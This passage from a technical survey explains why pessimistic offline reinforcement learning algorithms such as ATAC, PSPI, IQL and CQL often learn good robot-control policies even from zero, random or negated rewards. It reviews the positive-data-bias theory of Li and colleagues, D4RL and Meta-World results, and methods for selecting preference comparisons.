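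Li and colleagues derive admissibility for nine algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI, in environments with finitely many states and actions. CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer aren't among the nine. They also don't account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, which may be considerable for neural networks.

### When staying within the data is enough

The constrained problem still uses the wrong reward, so its solution can be bad. A dataset has positive data bias, by definition, if the solution isn't bad despite the wrong reward.

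Call a policy δ-approximately optimal if its learned return is at most δ below that of π† and X(π) is at most δ. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for a class of rewards if, for every r̂ in the class and every δ ≥ 0, all δ-approximately optimal policies satisfy

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε + O(δ),

where O(δ) stands for at most a constant times δ. A smaller ε means a stronger bias, and with ε = 0 the bias is infinite. The class doesn't have to contain the true reward.

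The main theorem combines this definition with the survival instinct. It assumes that the dataset covers both the best policy and π†, and that learned rewards lie between −1 and 1. For any r̂ in the class, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then has, with high probability,

regret ≤ ε + O(ι), where ι = δ + κ(δ) + o(1).

Here δ is a tolerance that the user can reduce by making the algorithm more pessimistic, with an R that grows roughly as 1/δ. The function κ(δ) is the largest gain in learned return that a policy could get by spending up to δ discounted steps outside the data, and the theorem assumes that κ(δ) goes to zero as δ does. The o(1) term vanishes as the dataset grows. More pessimism and more data can therefore make ι small, but ε depends only on the environment, the dataset and the reward class.

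With a zero reward, all policies have the same learned return, so every policy that stays within the data solves the constrained problem. The theorem therefore guarantees a good policy only if all of these policies are good. If some are much better than others, the choice between them depends on details such as PEVI's bias toward common actions.

Training on the negated reward is the worst case, because it selects the policy with the lowest true return among those that stay within the data. If that policy has a regret of at most ε, so does every other policy that stays within the data, so constrained training has a regret of at most ε whatever reward it uses.

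### Three sources of positive bias

**Shaped rewards.** If r̂ is within ε₁ of a shaped version of the true reward on every recorded state-action pair, the dataset is positively biased with ε = 2ε₁/(1 − γ). This is the earlier worst-case bound with the maximum error taken only over recorded pairs. Errors outside the data count only in proportion to the time the policy spends there, which pessimism keeps small. But a pair recorded even once counts toward the maximum. In the three-action example, the dataset contains the overrated action C, so the constraint doesn't exclude it, and ε₁ is 1 even though the average error is only 0.001.

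If an optimal policy produced all the data, any policy that stays within the data takes only optimal actions. The bias is then infinite for every reward between −1 and 1, including the negated true reward. If a deterministic, slightly suboptimal policy produced the data, ε equals that policy's regret.

Data from an expert who occasionally makes serious mistakes doesn't provide this protection. Suppose 2% of the delivery robot's recorded trips cross the flower bed, and r̂ rewards crushing flowers. Crossing is within the data, so the constrained solution crosses on every trip and earns a true reward of 0.2. A cloned policy crosses on about 2% of trips and earns 0.984. Imitation can therefore work well on data without a positive bias.

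Some datasets have a length bias, meaning that their longer trajectories are also the better ones, because recording stops when things go badly. On *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, a web page about their paper, Li, Misra and colleagues attribute this to ordinary ways of collecting data. People stop and reset a robot that is making no progress because their time is limited, and they intervene before a robot damages itself. A policy that stays within the recorded behaviour then has no long stretches of bad behaviour to follow.

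The paper gives two conditions on individual steps, each sufficient for length bias. The first is that every recorded reward is within ε′ of the highest possible reward. A policy that stays within the data then loses at most ε′ per step, so its regret is at most ε′/(1 − γ), or 10 when ε′ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The second is that every recorded action has a long-run value within ε′ of the best action's. This condition gives the same bound but allows low rewards along the way.

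A third condition concerns whole episodes of at most H steps. Li and colleagues conclude that ε is at most Hε′ if every recorded episode that lasts all H steps has a return within Hε′ of the best. This condition allows any number of bad episodes that end early, but it can fail when several behaviour policies produced the data.

### Datasets where the explanation should fail

If every episode has the same length, there is no length bias. Suppose a dataset contains a slow gait and a fast gait, each recorded for 1,000 steps. Both stay within the data, so a zero reward doesn't distinguish them, and training with a negated reward favors the slow one. HalfCheetah, the D4RL robot whose episodes don't end if it falls, has recordings of equal length, and the results of training on it depended on the reward except when the data came from an expert.

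Mixed behaviour policies weaken the bias by providing more ways to stay within the data, but they can also invalidate the condition on whole episodes. In Zhan and colleagues' counterexample, every recorded trajectory takes both actions, in one order or the other. Suppose that action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 0. Every recorded episode then has full length and earns 1, while the best possible return is 2, so the condition implies a regret of at most 1. But a policy that takes action 2 both times also stays within the data. This policy has a regret of 2, and training with the negated reward selects it. The two conditions on individual steps don't have this problem.

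Goal-reaching tasks can reverse the length bias, because a robot that succeeds quickly has a short episode. Suppose recording stops at success, failed attempts run for 500 steps, the reward is always zero, and γ = 0.998. Suppose also that the algorithm gives a value of −1,000 to any state with no recorded continuation. A success at step 100 is then worth 0.998¹⁰⁰ × (−1,000), or about −819, while a failed attempt is worth about −368. Pessimistic training therefore favours wandering for as long as possible, even though the successful recordings show how to reach the goal.

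Marking the goal as an absorbing state, one that the agent never leaves, reverses the preference. The algorithm then treats success as staying within the data forever, which is worth 0 under the zero reward. Li and colleagues ended successful episodes at the goal in their Meta-World experiments and marked the goal as absorbing. They note that data from the original environment generally has no positive bias, since all its episodes last 500 steps.

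The pessimism also has to be strong enough to outweigh the wrong reward. With the negated rewards in these experiments, a failed attempt can earn up to 1 per step, or about 316 over 500 discounted steps. Adding the −368 brings its value to at most about −52, below a marked success, which is worth at least 0. The settings for ATAC and PSPI allowed values as low as −1,000. If the lowest value were −500, the failed attempt could be worth about 132, more than a success at step 100 can earn.

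These calculations assume that the data contain no continuation after a timeout. But if a robot arm holds still during a failed attempt, that action returns it to the same recorded state, and a policy can repeat it forever without leaving the data. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in a version of the theory for fixed-length episodes, where the state includes the time step. That version still requires successful episodes to last longer than failed ones. Researchers can ensure this by adding one step that only an agent at the goal can take, or by cutting failed recordings one step short, as in the grid world.

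Marking a state as absorbing is harmful when the state is a failure. If the dataset marks a fallen hopper this way, a policy can stay within the data forever by falling. When training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues therefore removed the transitions in which Hopper and Walker2d fell. Their results on these robots depend on that choice as well as on the original recordings.

### Is the explanation circular?

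Positive data bias means, by definition, that approximate solutions of the constrained problem have a high true return, so an algorithm that finds one does well. The explanation would be circular if researchers inferred the bias only from the success of policies trained on wrong rewards.

The claim about pessimism is about the algorithms and doesn't rely on any assumption about true returns, so it isn't circular. It also leads to a separate prediction, that trained policies stay within the data longer than the recorded behaviour did.

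Researchers can sometimes check for the bias before training, either by plotting the length of each recorded trajectory against its true return or because they know that an expert produced the data. Li and colleagues made such plots for D4RL, and policies were generally less sensitive to the reward where long trajectories had high returns. In datasets whose trajectories were all the same length, the reward mattered, as the explanation predicted.

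These checks are only partial. A correlation between length and return doesn't guarantee that every policy within the data is good, because a policy can combine parts of different trajectories. Plotting returns also requires the true reward, which is unavailable in the applications where a wrong reward is a concern. Li and colleagues propose a numerical score for the bias, but they compute it from the true returns of policies trained on wrong rewards, so it measures the effect and can't independently explain it. They leave to future work how to measure the bias without training policies.

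In the D4RL and Meta-World experiments, the researchers also tuned the degree of pessimism for every algorithm except the Decision Transformer. They chose a separate setting for each dataset and reward, using the policies' true performance in the simulator. The results show that good settings exist, but someone without the true reward couldn't select them this way.

### What "doubly robust" means

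Li and colleagues call offline RL doubly robust because a pessimistic algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data is positively biased. They borrow the term from methods for estimating a policy's value from recorded data.

Even with a correct reward, the dataset has to cover the best policy. The two alternatives overlap, because a correct reward is the shaped-reward case with ε₁ = 0. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a somewhat inaccurate reward and a somewhat biased dataset will compensate for each other. In the worst case, the inaccurate reward leads to the worst behaviour that the dataset permits.

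Wider data coverage can improve the best policy that training can produce with an accurate reward, but it also means that training with an inaccurate reward can select from more bad policies. When the reward is poor, a narrower dataset of good behaviour may be better, so double robustness is not a reason to collect the most varied data possible.

The bias in the data can also work against the user. Li and colleagues warn that offline RL can reproduce gender or racial biases in recorded decisions, and that changing the reward may not easily correct these biases. For example, if a dataset of loan decisions contains almost no approvals for one group, a pessimistic algorithm may avoid approving applicants from that group even when the reward favours approval.

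### What "intrinsically safe" means

The theorem also limits how often the trained policy leaves the data. In episodes of fixed length, the probability of leaving at any point is at most ι. Li and colleagues conclude that if the data contains only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within it, the trained policy visits only safe states with high probability, even if the reward is wrong. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be safe, because people can stop it before an accident or delete the unsafe parts of the data afterwards.

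This claim is weaker than "intrinsically safe" may suggest. It gives no protection if the data contains unsafe states, so it depends on someone identifying them. Deleting unsafe transitions can also leave states with no recorded safe continuation. The result still allows a small probability that the policy goes outside the data, and it does not limit the resulting harm.

Li and colleagues tested the claim on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which a simulated point robot or car performs tasks and incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. They compared the resulting policies with published results from the best specialized safe-RL algorithm for each dataset. Those algorithms were designed to limit cost and used the full data. A policy counts as safe if its normalized cost is at most 1, here a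 total cost of 34.29.

| Method | Safe policies on 16 datasets | Normalized cost on the four circle datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC, filtered data | 9 | 2.79 to 5.96 |
| PSPI, filtered data | 6 | 2.39 to 5.99 |
| Best specialized algorithm for each dataset | 7 | 0.69 to 2.53 |

ATAC and PSPI were thus roughly comparable to the specialized algorithms by this measure, but had much higher costs on the circle tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that these datasets are difficult for every method, although one specialized algorithm found a safe policy on one of them.

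The filtered data contained no transitions with a cost, so a policy that stayed within it would have had a cost near zero. The lowest normalized cost for either method was 0.51, a total cost of about 17. The policies therefore still behaved unsafely at times, which suggests that they left the filtered data. The averages come from only three training runs per dataset, with settings selected by measured reward and cost. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary.

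## Benchmark tests with zero, constant, random and negated rewards

Training a policy on a deliberately wrong reward directly tests how much the policy depends on the reward. Shin et al. and Li et al. did this on standard offline datasets. On some datasets, the resulting policies performed as well as those trained on the true reward, and on others they did no better than random actions. The results also depended on the algorithm and, in some cases, on how the experimenters handled the ends of episodes.

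### Zero and constant rewards with AWR

Shin and colleagues wanted datasets on which to test learned rewards, so they first checked which D4RL datasets need a reward at all. They published the experiment in a preprint, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), and again in their 2023 paper, which summarizes the results differently.

They replaced every recorded reward with zero, or with the average reward of the dataset, and measured the true return of the trained policy. They ran four algorithms and published a table for one of them, AWR. Each figure is the average of three training runs, and the table doesn't show how much the runs varied. These are some of its 17 rows, in raw returns:

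| Dataset | True reward | Zero reward | Constant reward | "Random" | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
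| HalfCheetah-expert | 467.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-random | 123.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 18.3 | 0.0% |

In Maze2D, a ball has to reach a fixed target, but in the recorded data it travels to random places. A zero or constant reward doesn't indicate which place is the target, and policies trained with these rewards did about as well as random actions or worse. In Flow-merge, where the task is to direct simulated traffic at a point where two roads join, they did clearly worse than random actions. On Hopper-medium, however, the constant reward led to a slightly higher return than the true reward.

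The "Random" column almost certainly gives the return of a policy that acts at random, although Li and colleagues later described the experiment as a test of random rewards. The value does not vary among the five HalfCheetah datasets or among the five Hopper datasets, whereas training on random rewards would have produced different policies depending on whether the dataset recorded random or expert behavior. Shin and colleagues also use a random policy as the zero point when they normalize scores later in the paper.

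To summarize each row, Shin and colleagues compute a degradation percentage:

degradation = 100 × max(T − B, 0) / (T − W),

where T is the return with the true reward, and B and W are the best and worst of the other three returns. For Maze2D-umaze, this is (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or about 87%. They kept datasets with a degradation above 20% for their later tests of learned rewards. On 10 of the 17 datasets, the degradation was below 5%.

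The preprint divided by the absolute value of T instead and used a threshold of 25%. The result then depends on where the zero point of the return lies. HalfCheetah-random, whose true-reward return is close to zero, had a degradation of 539%, compared with 20.0% under the later formula. Both versions selected the same five datasets, with Kitchen-complete on the borderline in the preprint (25.0%) and HalfCheetah-random on the borderline in the paper (20.0%).

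Some of the table's degradation figures for the Kitchen datasets, in which a robot arm operates a microwave, a kettle and other objects, also don't match the returns it lists. For Kitchen-complete, the table shows a degradation of 25%, but the return is 0.3 with both the true and the zero reward, which implies 0%. Rounding could explain this, since returns of 0.333 and 0.25 would give exactly 25%. Rounding can't explain the 16.7% shown for Kitchen-mixed, because the constant reward led to a higher return than the true one (0.5 against 0.3), for which the formula gives 0%.

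A degradation of 0% can mean that an algorithm did equally well with every reward or equally badly. AWR did badly with every reward on HalfCheetah-expert, where its return with the true reward was only about a ninth of its return on the medium dataset. Poor data doesn't explain this, because behaviour cloning scored 92.9 on the expert data and 42.2 on the medium data in Li and colleagues' experiments.

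### How a constant reward becomes informative

Shin and colleagues explain part of their results with a short derivation. AWR imitates each recorded action with the weight

exp( (R − V(s)) / β ),

where R is the discounted return recorded from that step onwards, V(s) is the estimated average of such returns in state s, and β controls how strongly the weights differ. If every reward is zero, then R and V(s) are zero, every weight is 1, and AWR is identical to behaviour cloning.

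With a constant reward c, an action followed by k more steps has a return of

R = c (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ).

If all trajectories from a state have the same length, these returns are equal and AWR is again behaviour cloning, at least in a deterministic environment. If some end sooner, the returns differ. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a hopper that falls after 100 steps has a return of about 63, and one that stays up for 500 steps has a return of about 99. AWR then gives more weight to actions that kept the hopper upright longer. A negative constant would have the opposite effect.

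The results fit this explanation. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, and a constant reward led to a higher return than a zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. On Hopper-random, the return was 129.8 with the constant reward and 29.1 with the zero reward. HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, and the constant reward did better on only three of the five HalfCheetah datasets, by small margins.

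The degradation percentage does not show this difference because it uses the best of the replacement rewards. It is 0% for Hopper-random, even though replacing the true reward with zero removed about 90% of the policy's advantage over random actions.

### Five algorithms on D4RL

Li and colleagues replaced the reward for each transition with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They tested ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. They trained about 16,000 policies, including those for choosing settings and for the safety tests. Each final score is an average over 10 training runs with 50 test episodes each.

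The table shows normalized scores on three datasets that gave very different results. The wrong-reward runs on Hopper left out the falls, so the table also shows true-reward results without falls.

| Dataset and algorithm | True | True, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hopper-medium** | | | | | |
| ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| PSPI | 94.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
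| IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 62.4 | – | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| **Hopper-medium-replay** | | | | | |
| ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| PSPI | 101.4 | 99.1 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 84.0 | – | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
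| **HalfCheetah-medium-expert** | | | | | |
| ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| PSPI | 86.7 | – | 52.6 | 49.8 | 42.2 |
| IQL | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| CQL | 75.2 | – | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 78.8 | – | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |

On Hopper-medium, ATAC and PSPI scored at least 88 with every wrong reward. Behaviour cloning scored 53.3 and the recorded behaviour scored 44.3, so imitation alone cannot explain the result. The recorded hoppers stayed up for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. ATAC's policy lasted 999.7 steps when trained on a zero reward and 808.4 when trained on the true one. The true-reward policy scored about 10.5 points per hundred steps, compared with 9.4 for the zero-reward policy, so it probably ran faster and fell more often.

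The hopper-medium-replay dataset includes many ways of staying upright without running well. After training on the negated reward, PSPI's policy stayed upright for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31.0. Behaviour cloning on the expert dataset kept the hopper upright for about as long and scored 110.6. The survival instinct kept the robot to behaviour found in the data, but PSPI needed the true reward to select a fast gait.

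On HalfCheetah-medium-expert, ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL scored between 37.9 and 42.4 with the negated reward. These scores are close to the 42.2 for behaviour cloning trained on the medium recordings alone, and far below the 92.9 for behaviour cloning trained on the expert ones. The negated reward therefore seems to have led these algorithms to learn the worse of the two recorded gaits, as the theory of pessimism predicts for data without a length bias.

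When the data came only from an expert, the reward made little difference to most algorithms. ATAC scored between 110.7 and 111.1 on Hopper-expert with each of the four rewards. The exceptions were IQL and CQL on the same dataset. CQL's score fell from 101.2 with the true reward to 0.7 with a zero reward.

Insensitivity to the reward can also be a sign of failure, as on HalfCheetah-random. ATAC scored 2.2 there with the true reward and with all three replacements. CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward, 1.0 with the zero reward and −5.4 with the negated reward. The dataset therefore contained enough information for CQL to learn something from the true reward, but ATAC did not.

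The Decision Transformer depended least on the reward, with scores on HalfCheetah-medium-expert between 78.3 and 81.1. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it doesn't explicitly maximize return. With a zero reward, the return still to be collected is always zero, so the network predicts recorded actions with no indication of which were better. It still scored well on HalfCheetah-medium-expert, but on Hopper-medium it stayed near 63 with every reward, about 30 points below the policies ATAC trained with wrong rewards.

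### The effect of removing falls

The wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker2d differed from the standard runs in both the reward and the data, from which falls had been removed. In D4RL, a transition marked as the end of an episode contains a placeholder instead of a valid next state, so Li and colleagues had to delete the whole transition rather than just the mark. To separate the effects of these two changes, they also trained on the true reward with the falls removed. They left out the Decision Transformer, which doesn't use end-of-episode marks.

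The paper reports that removing the falls made little difference to ATAC and PSPI. This is true of most of the datasets but not of Hopper-random, where ATAC's score with the true reward rose from 5.6 to 18.8 and PSPI's rose from 7.2 to 17.1. ATAC scored 22.6 with a zero reward, which is far above 5.6 but within the noise of 18.8, so most of the zero reward's apparent benefit on this dataset came from the missing falls. The negated reward still did better, at 30.5.

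Removing the falls from the data often sharply lowered the scores of IQL and CQL, even with the true reward. CQL's score dropped from 81.4 to 2.1 on Walker2d-medium, and IQL's dropped from 110.3 to 24.3 on Hopper-expert. Li and colleagues suggest that training the value function becomes less stable without end-of-episode markers.

CQL scored 2.0 on Walker2d-medium with a zero reward, but the wrong reward did not cause this failure, since CQL scored only 2.1 with the true reward on the same transitions. Li and colleagues also tried CQL with the network architecture they used for ATAC, and it failed on this dataset in much the same way. On Hopper-medium-replay, however, wrong rewards did lower ATAC's score, from 99.4 with the true reward to at most 77.2.

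HalfCheetah never ends an episode early, so the comparisons on that robot don't have this problem.

### How the settings were chosen

Li and colleagues chose ATAC's pessimism setting separately for each dataset and reward. This setting is a coefficient that controls how closely the value function must fit the data, and a smaller coefficient allows more pessimism. With the negated reward, they chose a smaller coefficient than with the true reward on 10 of the 15 D4RL datasets and the same coefficient on the other five. This agrees with the theoretical requirement that pessimism be strong enough to outweigh a misleading reward. A user who kept the setting that worked best with a correct reward might therefore get a worse policy from a wrong one than these scores suggest.

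Li and colleagues compared the settings on only two training runs each, so the selection was noisy. For PSPI on Hopper-medium-expert with random rewards, the chosen setting averaged 101.1 in those two runs but only 58.8 in the ten new ones. The final scores come from the new runs, so lucky results during selection don't inflate them. But the selection may have missed a better setting in some of the cases with low scores.

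### Goal-reaching tasks in Meta-World

For each of the 15 Meta-World tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 110 trajectories. A hand-written controller produced 10 of them, and the same controller with random noise added to its actions produced the other 100. They tested the trained policies on goals that did not appear in the data. Averaging their published success rates over the 15 tasks gives:

| Algorithm | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
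|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| PSPI | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| IQL | 69% | 70% | 56% |
| CQL | 48% | 43% | 42% |
| Decision Transformer | 59% | 59% | 60% |

Behaviour cloning, which uses no reward, averaged 71%. On these datasets, the true reward therefore gave ATAC an average advantage of only about two percentage points over the negated reward or behaviour cloning. Only IQL had a large drop, and only with the negated reward.

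Results on individual tasks varied much more. On peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero and 92% with the negated reward, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning. On the hand-insert task, ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% with zero, close to behaviour cloning's 39%. On bin-picking, behaviour cloning succeeded 72% of the time, while ATAC succeeded at most about half the time whether the reward was true, zero or negated. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to overfitting or to the difficulty of planning over many steps.

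These averages depend on how the data were recorded as much as on the tasks. The data came from a competent controller, and ending successful episodes at the goal introduced a length bias that recordings from the original environment generally lack. Policies trained on two different datasets for the same Meta-World task can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on the reward.

### A score for data bias

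Li and colleagues propose to summarize the results for a dataset in one number. Let J* be an estimate of the best possible return, and let J_worst be the lowest true return among the policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards. The estimated positive bias is

J* / max(J* − J_worst, 0).

The estimated bias is the best return, J*, divided by the difference between J* and the return of the worst of these policies. If J* is 100, the normalized score of the reference expert, then ATAC's lowest wrong-reward score on Hopper-medium, 91.5, gives a bias of 100/8.5, or about 11.8. The bias is 100/51.9, or about 1.9, on Hopper-medium-replay and 100/59, or about 1.7, on HalfCheetah-medium-expert. It is 1 if the worst policy scores zero and infinite if the worst policy reaches J*. Li and colleagues report an infinite bias for ATAC on Hopper-expert and Walker2d-expert.

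High values of the score are very sensitive to the estimate of J*. Raising the estimate from 100 to 110 halves the bias of Hopper-medium to about 5.9. The score also depends on the algorithm. With J* = 100, the bias of Hopper-medium is 11.8 with ATAC, 8.6 with PSPI and 1.6 with CQL. A low value can mean that the dataset permits bad behaviour or that the algorithm failed for some other reason.

The bias score and the degradation percentage can also give opposite impressions, because the bias score uses the worst replacement reward and the degradation percentage uses the best. CQL scored 81.2 on HalfCheetah-medium-expert with a zero reward and 75.2 with the true one, so its degradation is 0%. But it scored only 42.4 with the negated reward, which gives a bias of about 1.7. The zero reward tests whether the algorithm needs any reward information on this dataset, while the negated reward tests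 how much damage a misleading reward can do.

### Screening datasets for reward learning

To compare methods for learning rewards, researchers need datasets on which a bad reward leads to a bad policy. Shin and colleagues screened D4RL with the 20% threshold, but their selection applies mainly to AWR. They rejected Hopper-medium-replay, with a degradation of 0%, and HalfCheetah-medium-expert, with 11.4%. Applying the same formula to ATAC's scores, with random rewards in place of the constant one, gives about 22% and 49%, so both datasets would pass. Researchers therefore need to screen a dataset with the algorithm that will later train policies on the learned rewards.

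Because of these findings, Choi, Jung and colleagues created new datasets for *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They note that most papers on offline preference learning had tested their methods on D4RL, where good scores can come from the survival instinct. The new datasets use Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated control tasks.

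Choi and colleagues report that existing preference-learning methods failed on many of the new tasks even with many labels. This is some evidence that the data alone did not lead those methods to a good policy. It does not establish that the reward caused the failures, because an algorithm can also fail with the true reward, as ATAC did on HalfCheetah-random. A dataset is useful here only if an algorithm scores high on it with the true reward and much lower with wrong rewards.

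Behaviour cloning provides a partial check that takes less compute. If it matches offline RL with the true reward, as it did on the new Hopper datasets in Minari, a high score requires no reward information. But if offline RL does better, the reward need not be the cause. ATAC exceeded behaviour cloning by about 41 points on Hopper-medium with a reward of zero. Similarly, CQL's 18-point lead over behaviour cloning on Minari's point mazes doesn't establish that CQL needed the reward there. Training CQL on a zero reward would test this directly.

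### Labelling only part of a dataset with zero

Some researchers assign artificial rewards because part of their data has no rewards. Li and colleagues cite *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Yu and colleagues (2022), as one of two papers that give every unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward, which is zero if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Unlike in the experiments above, the labelled transitions here keep their true rewards, so the algorithm can still learn the task from them. The zero label is too low for every unlabelled transition that earned something, but it is never too high. The earlier bound for such lower estimates therefore applies, and only the unlabelled state-action pairs that the best policy visits can add to the regret. If that policy spends 10% of its time on them and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 10 out of a possible return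 of 100. This assumes that the labelled rewards are correct, that no pair appears both with and without a label, and that the algorithm also handles actions missing from the data.

Whether zero is a safe label for unlabelled transitions depends on the range of rewards. Li and colleagues shifted the Meta-World rewards to lie between −1 and 0, which makes zero the highest possible reward. Giving zero to unlabelled transitions would make them look better than almost all labelled ones, so the safe label on this scale is −1.

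Li and colleagues cite a related method from Smith and colleagues (2023), who run offline RL with a reward that indicates only whether a transition came from an expert. This reward does not depend on the task, but unlike a zero reward, it lets the algorithm favor expert transitions over others.

### What a high score shows about a learned reward

Shin and colleagues report later results on a scale where random actions score 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. With the same method for choosing comparisons, policies trained on their preference-learned rewards scored 93.6 on Hopper-medium and 93.5 on Maze2D-umaze. Policies trained on a constant reward score about 104 on Hopper-medium and 13 on Maze2D-umaze, and those trained on a zero reward score about 83 and 10. The Hopper result is therefore almost no evidence that the learned reward was accurate, while the maze result is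 strong evidence that the learned reward contained information about where the target was.

Even in the maze, a high score shows only that the reward was good enough to lead this algorithm to a good policy on this dataset. The reward may still be badly wrong for behaviour that the dataset doesn't contain, or for behaviour in the dataset that the algorithm avoided for other reasons. These errors could matter if someone used the same reward with a wider dataset, a less pessimistic algorithm or online training.

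A low score is equally hard to interpret without a comparison. CQL scored 4.4 on Hopper-medium-replay when trained with the true reward, after the experimenters had removed the falls. If it had scored 4.4 with a learned reward, it would have been easy to blame the reward model.

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline RL algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. For a learned reward, this comparison is informative only if all runs use the same transitions, end-of-episode markers and amount of tuning. The policy trained on the learned reward should then perform nearly as well as the one trained on the true reward, and should outperform the best policy trained on an uninformative reward by more than the variation between training runs.

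## Experiments with preference-learned and corrupted rewards

A reward model trained on human comparisons is usually only partly accurate. It may be trained on only ten comparisons, or on hundreds of which a fifth are labeled wrong. It may also fit its training data but fail elsewhere. Researchers have tested each of these problems and proposed remedies. Many of the tests use datasets on which a zero or constant reward already produces a good policy, so some of the reported gains are weak evidence about the learned reward.

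### Too few comparisons

Shin and colleagues trained policies after a handful of comparisons. They simulated the answers, always preferring the segment with the higher true return. They chose the pairs either at random or with one of four methods based on uncertainty. These methods estimate uncertainty with either an ensemble of networks or dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network so that its repeated predictions differ. They then pick the pair with either the most disagreement, measured by the p(1 − p) score described earlier, or the highest information gain.

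Information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose half the networks give segment A a 51% chance of winning and the other half give it 49%. The vote is evenly split, so the disagreement score is at its maximum, but every prediction is close to 50% and the information gain is almost zero. If the two halves predict 99% and 1%, the disagreement score is the same, but the information gain is about 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.

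The table shows results on the five datasets that passed the screening for reward sensitivity. Random actions score 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The last column shows the better of the earlier zero-reward and constant-reward results on the same scale.

| Dataset | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain | Best uninformative reward |
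|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 | 13 |
| Maze2D-medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 | −11 |
| Flow-merge-random | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 | −73 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 80 |
| Kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 | 75 to 100 |

The first three rows are the useful ones, because policies trained with uninformative rewards scored low there. In the medium maze, 15 comparisons gave a score of 86.4 when selected by ensemble disagreement and 71.6 when selected at random. In Flow-merge, random pairs did best, which contradicts the paper's summary that ensemble disagreement beat them on all five tasks. Dropout with information gain did worse than random pairs on every task. All scores are averages of only three runs.

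None of the HalfCheetah policies learned to run, so their high scores mean little. Training with an uninformative reward already gives a score of 80, and the score of 100 corresponds to a return of 11, compared with about 4,100 on the medium dataset.

Tasks that no recording shows from start to finish provide better evidence. In CartPole, a cart slides along a track and carries a hinged pole. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories of 200 random actions each and used this dataset to teach three behaviours. The balancing policy kept the pole up and the cart in view for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the recordings. Another policy spun the pole clockwise for 128 steps, up from 71, and a third spun it counter-clockwise for 190, up from 72. The two spinning policies learned opposite behaviours from the same data, so the difference had to come from the reward. In a maze, 25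 comparisons were enough to teach a policy to go around a forbidden region.

Six people also supplied answers. In the medium maze, policies trained on their answers reached a return of 122.6, or about 87 on the scale above, close to the result with simulated answers. Pooling the six people's answers gave a better maze policy than most individuals' answers did. All six also taught the point robot to drive counter-clockwise laps.

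### Choosing comparisons by their effect on the policy

Networks can disagree strongly about a dead end that no good route enters. Asking people about it improves the reward model and leaves the policy unchanged. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, therefore select pairs by value instead of reward. They train several reward networks, train a value function V for each, and look for the two segments τ₁ and τ₂ and the two value functions Vᵢ and Vⱼ that maximize

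| [Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)] − [Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂)] |.

If the value functions give τ₁ values of 10 and 4 but both give τ₂ a value of 7, the score is 6. If they differ by 6 on both segments, the score is 0, because comparing the segments can't resolve a difference they share. Updating the value functions after every answer takes extra computing time.

When training the final policy, OPRIDE also uses a smaller discount factor where the value estimates vary most, so that uncertain estimates count for less. Factors of 0.7 to 0.8 worked well. If the next state has an estimated value of 50, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces it to 49.5, while a factor of 0.7 reduces it to 35.

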